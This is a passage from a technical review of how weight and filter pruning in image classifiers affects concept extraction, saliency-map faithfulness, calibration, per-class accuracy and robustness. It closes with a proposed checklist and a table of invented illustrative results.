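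Finally, the extra training could be responsible. *Sparse but Not Simpler* tested this by also fine-tuning a vision transformer without pruning it. The study fitted a sparse autoencoder to each model and measured how well the autoencoder's features distinguished one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.687 for the original model, 0.673 after fine-tuning alone, and 0.661 after pruning 70% of the weights and fine-tuning. About half the decline therefore occurred without pruning. In a second transformer, pruning again made the features less distinctive, while fine-tuning alone made them more distinctive. This is modest evidence that pruning can make features less distinctive, but the effect is small and was measured in transformers rather than convolutional networks.

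### Mixed concepts alongside stable units

Suwal and colleagues report mixed concepts at a much lower pruning level than the level where Frankle and Bau's count of interpretable units began to fall. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept after 89% pruning, although the total count had fallen slightly. CRAFT's concepts are combinations of units, so they will change if many units come to detect different concepts, even if no concepts merge. Network dissection could also miss real merging, since it records only each unit's best-matching concept.

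The tasks also differed. Frankle and Bau's network had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which differ only in detail. ImageNette has ten classes that look very different, so a network can probably identify a parachute from a patch of sky and a few bright colours. Separate representations of canopies, lines and backgrounds would then help it less, with or without pruning. If so, the concepts mixed more because the task was easy than because the network had too few weights, and the same pruning should mix concepts less in a network trained on full ImageNet.

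### Measurements that could settle the question

Reconstruction error can show whether the network has merged concepts or CRAFT's rank is too low. In the table, both networks have the activations (4, 0, 0) for the canopy, and CRAFT with a rank of 2 gives exactly the same two concepts and the same coefficients for both.

| | Water crop | Fold crop | Error with two concepts | Error with three concepts |
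|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network has merged the patterns | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| The rank is too low | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

If pruning merges concepts, a pruned network should need fewer concepts than the original to reach the same relative error on the same crops. If the concepts are mixed because the rank is too low, the error will keep falling and the concepts will separate as the rank rises. Plotting the error against the rank, say from 2 to 50, requires no new training.

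Researchers could also check for merging without the factorisation, by comparing activation vectors directly. The cosine of the angle between two non-negative vectors runs from 0, when they share no active units, to 1, when they point the same way. For water and folds, it is 1 in the merged network and 0.8 in the other. Researchers could take crops of known content, average the activations for each kind of content, and see whether the averages become more similar with pruning.

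Comparing concepts between networks takes more care, because unit 12 in one network may be unrelated to unit 12 in another. It is safer to compare the coefficients that two concepts give to the same crops. Repeating the factorisation from several random starts, and the training from several random initial weights, would show how well concepts match without pruning. The starts must actually differ, since runs that share a starting point can agree at the end for that reason alone, as *Ablating Archetypes* warns. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) offers further metrics for comparing extraction methods.

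The CRAFT paper tests whether people find a concept coherent, which none of these measures shows. Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With concepts from an unpruned ResNet-50, 36 machine learning experts found the intruder 70.19% of the time and 37 laypeople 61.08%. For concepts refined at an earlier layer, the figures rose to 74.81% and 67.03%, though only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant.

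Running the same test at each pruning level would replace visual judgement with a number, as long as participants didn't know which network the crops came from. The test wouldn't need many people. In the original, 37 laypeople each judged 15 sets of this kind, giving 555 answers and a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the answers are independent, so a drop from 61% to 50% would be obvious. However, people would also struggle with concepts that a low rank had mixed, so the test would need to cover several ranks before anyone could attribute a drop to pruning.

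## How much sparsity is too much

The studies described so far do not agree on how many weights to remove from a network if one still wants to explain it. In the table, sparsity levels are the share of weights removed, and accuracies in brackets are for the unpruned networks.

| Study | Network and data | Pruning and retraining | Measure | Best level | Decline from | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
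| Suwal and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNette | Single weights, reset and retrained | Concept coherence, by eye | Up to 20% | 30% | 85.6% (84.2%) |
| Suwal and colleagues | Same networks | Same | ROAD, Vanilla Gradients | 20% | Never below unpruned | – |
| Suwal and colleagues | Same networks | Same | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 50–70% | None | – |
| Weber and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNette | Single convolutional weights, fine-tuned | Naming objects from maps | 50% | 75% | (97%) |
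| Park and colleagues | VGG16, ImageNet | Single weights in one cut, fine-tuned | Overlap of maps with outlines | Unpruned | 60% | 73.3% (73.4%) |
| Cassano and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ImageNet | Single weights, learning-rate rewinding | Overlap of maps with objects | No clear peak | None | – |
| Tan | Small network, digits | Optimal Brain Damage, no retraining | Similarity to the unpruned network's maps | Unpruned | 10–30% | Almost unchanged |
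| Ghosh and Batmanghelich | ResNet-50, birds | Lottery-ticket rounds of 10% | Change in top named concepts | Unpruned | 10% | (84.8%) |
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Single weights, weight rewinding | Number of interpretable units | Level up to 83% | Beyond 83% | Starts to fall |
| von Rad and Seuffert | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | Weights, filters or input channels, mostly retrained | Machine Interpretability Score | No trend | None | – |

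These studies have no shared definition of "moderate" or "heavy" pruning. Suwal and colleagues treat removing half the weights as aggressive pruning. Weber and colleagues, who also used ImageNette, treat it as a low compression rate, but they count only the weights in the convolutional layers, and half of those is about 5% of the weights in the whole network. Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 still had its original number of interpretable units after losing five sixths of its weights.

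The thresholds are also approximate, because a decline can start anywhere between two tested levels. In Frankle and Bau's study, it could have started between 83.2% and 86.6%, the next round of pruning. In Weber and colleagues' study, it could have started between 50% and 75%. Park and colleagues tested nothing below 60% on ImageNet, so their decline could have started at almost any level up to 60%.

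### What moves the threshold

The threshold can depend heavily on how interpretability is measured. In Suwal and colleagues' six ImageNette networks, the concepts looked worse from 30% sparsity onwards, while the Integrated Gradients maps had their best faithfulness scores at 50–70%. Both results come from the same networks, so differences in training or data can't explain the gap. A sparsity level that is safe for saliency maps may therefore be too high for concepts.

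Network size may also affect how much pruning a network tolerates, since a larger network has more weights to spare, but it doesn't explain why the ImageNette concepts deteriorated so early. A ResNet-18 keeps about 7.7 million weights after 30% pruning, and this one had to separate only ten classes. Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 had to separate 1,000 classes, and it had as many interpretable units as before when 83.2% pruning left it with about 4.2 million weights.

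A network can lose more of its parameters before its accuracy falls if its task is easier. *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer et al., 2024) removed filters from networks trained on ImageNet without retraining them. On all 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 could lose only a couple of percent of their parameters before accuracy fell. On three classes, ResNet-18 kept 95% of its accuracy after losing 41% of its filters.

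On an easy task, pruning may degrade concepts sooner even though accuracy holds for longer, because the task requires less separation between them. Accuracy would then be least informative about the concepts on small, easy datasets such as ImageNette, which several of these studies used.

Retraining also raises the level of sparsity a network can reach before it loses accuracy, as in Han and colleagues' tests on AlexNet. Its effect on explanations is less predictable. With retraining, Tan's maps became less stable in some tests and slightly more stable in others.

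Finally, removing the same share of filters can remove different shares of the weights, depending on the network. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) removed 55% of the filters from two networks that classify photographs of scenes. When they chose the filters by their own method, this removed 58% of VGG-16's parameters but only 42% of ResNet-50's.

### Networks that predict depth and surface direction

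Demetriou and colleagues found thresholds at fairly high sparsity in networks that predict each pixel's object class, depth, or surface normal (the direction the surface faces). Grad-CAM explains class scores, but depth and surface normals have no classes, so the researchers sorted those predictions into five ranges of depth and eight ranges of direction and drew a map for each range.

They measured faithfulness with Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), which resembles ROAD but removes whole patches of similar pixels. After each removal, IROF compares the network's output with its original output. The score is the area over the resulting curve.

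The faithfulness of explanations for depth predictions was stable until 75% of the network had been pruned. For surface normals, it hardly changed before 90%. For object labels, it declined only around 90%, and only when whole filters or channels were removed. The error in the depth predictions grew faster and faster as pruning increased, so falling accuracy was probably at least as early a warning sign as falling faithfulness.

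Demetriou and colleagues conclude that pruning poses a negligible risk to faithfulness, because a network pruned far enough to lose it would be too inaccurate to use. But on ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that the overlap between their maps and the objects fell by more than five points while accuracy stayed the same, which is a reason for caution. IROF scores also can't distinguish better maps from more fragile networks without comparing them with random removal.

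The study gives some support to the idea that removing single weights does less harm than removing filters. However, the researchers removed single weights only from DeepLab, and filters or channels only from two versions of another network, SegNet-MTAN, so the difference could come from the networks rather than the type of pruning.

### Three ways to choose the filters

For a cleaner comparison, Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, pruned the same VGG16, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with three existing methods for choosing filters. Accuracy started at 71.26%. It began to fall significantly at 25% pruning with L1-norm and Soft Filter Pruning, but only at 55% with HRank. The choice of filters more than doubled the amount of pruning possible before accuracy fell significantly.

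They also correlated the heat maps of the pruned and unpruned networks. With HRank, the correlation stayed almost constant up to 55% pruning, while with the other two methods it fell continuously. Like Tan's comparisons, this measures similarity to the unpruned network's maps, not faithfulness.

Their other measure was calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

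$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{S}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group and $S$ is the total number of images. Suppose a network classifies 60 images with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

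The unpruned VGG16 had a similar calibration error, 12.61. Pruning 50% with HRank lowered it by 35%, to about 8.2, and reduced accuracy by 2.14%. Pruning 70% lowered the calibration error by 77%, but accuracy dropped further. A network that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low. With the other two methods, the calibration error rose rapidly once accuracy began to fall, so the improvement isn't a general effect of pruning. Even for the HRank networks, the best sparsity would be about 55% judged by the similarity of the maps and at least 70% judged by calibration.

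### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

Overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide large changes in single classes. If nine of ten equally sized classes each gain half a percentage point and the other loses 4.5, overall accuracy stays the same.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each pruning level to see how pruning changed accuracy on individual classes and predictions on individual images. On ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 and gradually removed the smallest weights during training. They tested whether each class's accuracy relative to the overall accuracy differed between the pruned and unpruned networks, at a significance level of 5%. They also compared the most common prediction for each image among the 30 pruned networks with the most common among the 30 unpruned ones, and called the image a pruning identified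 exemplar (PIE) if the two differed.

| Weights removed | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.68% |
| 30% | 68 | 1,819 | 76.46% |
| 50% | 170 | 2,193 | 75.87% |
| 70% | 372 | 3,073 | 75.02% |
| 90% | 637 | 5,136 | 72.60% |

At 50% pruning, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where no pruning level affected more than two of the ten classes.

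The counts at light pruning are much weaker evidence of selective damage than those at 70% and 90%. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would seem affected even if pruning did nothing, which is not far below the 68 found at 30%. The PIE counts probably include chance differences too. When Hooker and colleagues stored the weights as 16-bit numbers instead of pruning them, accuracy hardly changed, but they still counted 2,019 PIEs, more than at 30% pruning.

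PIEs are hard even for unpruned networks, which correctly classified only 39.81% of the PIEs from 90% pruning. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe a mixed sample of 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. They saw several objects in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others, and said that 44% of the PIEs required fine distinctions between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. So some of the apparent damage from pruning is on images with no single correct label.

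Interpretability studies tend to leave out images that a network misclassifies. Park and colleagues scored only the maps for correct predictions, and in their pre-study, Weber and colleagues used only photographs that all three networks had classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images makes the maps easier to compare, but it probably understates how much pruning changes a network's explanations.

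Accuracy on clean images also hides a growing sensitivity to damaged ones. Hooker and colleagues measured this with ImageNet-C, a version of the test images with artificial corruptions:

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Changed brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% |

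With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 4 points on clean images but by 17 points on images with impulse noise, a relative drop of 40%. (The paper's text gives the 40% figure for shot noise, but its table lists 30% for shot noise.) The extra loss on noisy images was much smaller with 70% of the weights removed. Fragility is therefore a more serious objection to the faithfulness gains reported for heavily pruned networks than to those reported at 20% pruning, although the pixels ROAD fills in damage an image differently from noise.

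Later work confirmed the uneven effect on classes. *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) documented growing differences in accuracy between classes across more than 100,000 pruned image classifiers. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that pruning can also create or widen gaps in accuracy between groups. They attribute this partly to how far each group lies from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, because a small shift in the network can change its answer for images close to the boundary but not for those far from it.

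*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that unpruned networks for facial attributes were already biased, predicting the rarer value of each attribute too seldom. Auditors therefore have to compare a pruned network with the original, or they may blame pruning for errors that were there before.

### Pruning with explanations in mind

Several methods use explanation techniques to decide what to prune. Most are designed to keep the network accurate, and few of the papers test whether its explanations improve.

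Yeom and colleagues rank filters by their relevance under layer-wise relevance propagation. They run a few images through the network, then pass the score back from layer to layer and give each unit a share in proportion to its positive contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\, R_j$$

$R_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$, $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 has two inputs, one with activation 10 and weight 0.3, and the other with activation 0.5 and weight 2. Their contributions are 3 and 1, so they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.3 first, even though its input contributes three times as much as the other.

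This ranking preserved accuracy better than ranking by weight size. When Yeom and colleagues removed 55% of ResNet-50's filters, fine-tuning after each step, its accuracy on the scene photographs fell from 88.28% to 85.38% with this ranking and to 80.17% with ranking by weight size. They measured accuracy, loss, network size and computation, but left for future work which image features pruning affects most and whether it causes networks to classify images correctly for the wrong reasons.

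Relevance propagation has several rules, and Hatefi and colleagues searched for the combination that gave the highest average accuracy over pruning rates from 0% to 95%. On three ImageNet classes and without retraining, pruning with this combination could remove 45% of ResNet-50's filters while keeping 95% of its accuracy, compared with 27% for Yeom and colleagues' rule and 5% for random pruning.

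Hatefi and colleagues also looked at the explanations, but only in a vision transformer pruned to recognise two breeds of corgi. With the tuned rules, the transformer's heat maps stayed similar to the originals through more pruning than with random pruning or the earlier rule. This is evidence that the tuned rules preserve explanations better, but not that they improve them. The similarity of the maps correlated with the network's confidence at 0.99, though two quantities that both fall as pruning increases usually correlate strongly. They also found that rules known to give faithful maps for this transformer were not the best for pruning it, so success at pruning doesn't guarantee good explanations.

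In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) test each unit's causal effect instead. They cut the unit's outgoing connections and measure the relative change in the probability of the correct class. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the effect is −0.25. They average this over many images and check separately for each class whether the change is statistically significant. A unit is critical if it significantly affects at least one class and cutting it lowers the probability on average. The method works backwards from the output and removes each non-critical unit right after testing it. It removes critical units only at the end, and only if the user wants a smaller network.

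The separate tests should help protect units that matter for only a few classes. Hooker and colleagues found the damage concentrated in a few classes, but Bauvin and colleagues report average accuracy, not accuracy by class. On ten ImageNet classes and without fine-tuning, the area under ResNet-50's curve of accuracy against pruning was 80.3 with C-SWAP, 24.0 with pruning by weight size and 30.8 with random pruning. They call C-SWAP "explainability-aware" because it uses a causal explanation to choose units, but their main experiments don't measure whether the pruned network is easier to explain.

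PruneGrad aims for better explanations, but it prunes the network separately for each image, so it doesn't produce a smaller classifier. According to *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), removing the neurons that contribute least to one prediction makes the remaining network's gradient a much better saliency map for that image. Among methods that do produce a smaller classifier, Park and colleagues' map matching is the clearest case of training for explanations and then measuring them.

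### A check for choosing a pruning level

The following procedure is a synthesis of controls from the studies above, and no one appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Decide in advance which pruning levels to test, which kind of explanation matters and how much accuracy is expendable. Searching many levels for the best score invites accidental sweet spots.
2. Train several unpruned networks from different random starts, ideally five or more, and prune each of them to every level. Give the unpruned networks the same extra training as the pruned ones. Their spread shows how much each measure varies without pruning.
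3. Compare accuracy overall, by class and on corrupted images. ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Small drops count only if they recur across the random starts.
4. Measure faithfulness as the gap between removing the most relevant pixels and removing random ones. Use the same images for every network, and report images whose prediction changed separately instead of dropping them.
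5. Extract concepts from the same image crops in every network, with several ranks and repeated factorisations. Match the concepts between networks by the coefficients they give to the same crops, and have people judge coherence without knowing the pruning level.
6. Choose the highest level at which every measure that matters stays within the range of the unpruned networks. Confirm it with new random starts and images that played no part in the choice.

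The invented results below show how the measures can lead to different choices. Concept match is the average correlation between the coefficients of matched concepts in two networks.

| | Accuracy | Largest drop in a class | Map's lead over random removal | Concept match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of unpruned networks | 84–86% | Up to 3 points | 11–13 points | 0.80–0.86 |
| 30% removed | 85% | 2 points | 12 points | 0.82 |
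| 50% removed | 85% | 3 points | 12 points | 0.71 |
| 70% removed | 84% | 9 points | 8 points | 0.64 |

If only overall accuracy mattered, 70% pruning would be acceptable here. The limit should be 50% for someone who relies on saliency maps and 30% for someone who relies on concepts.
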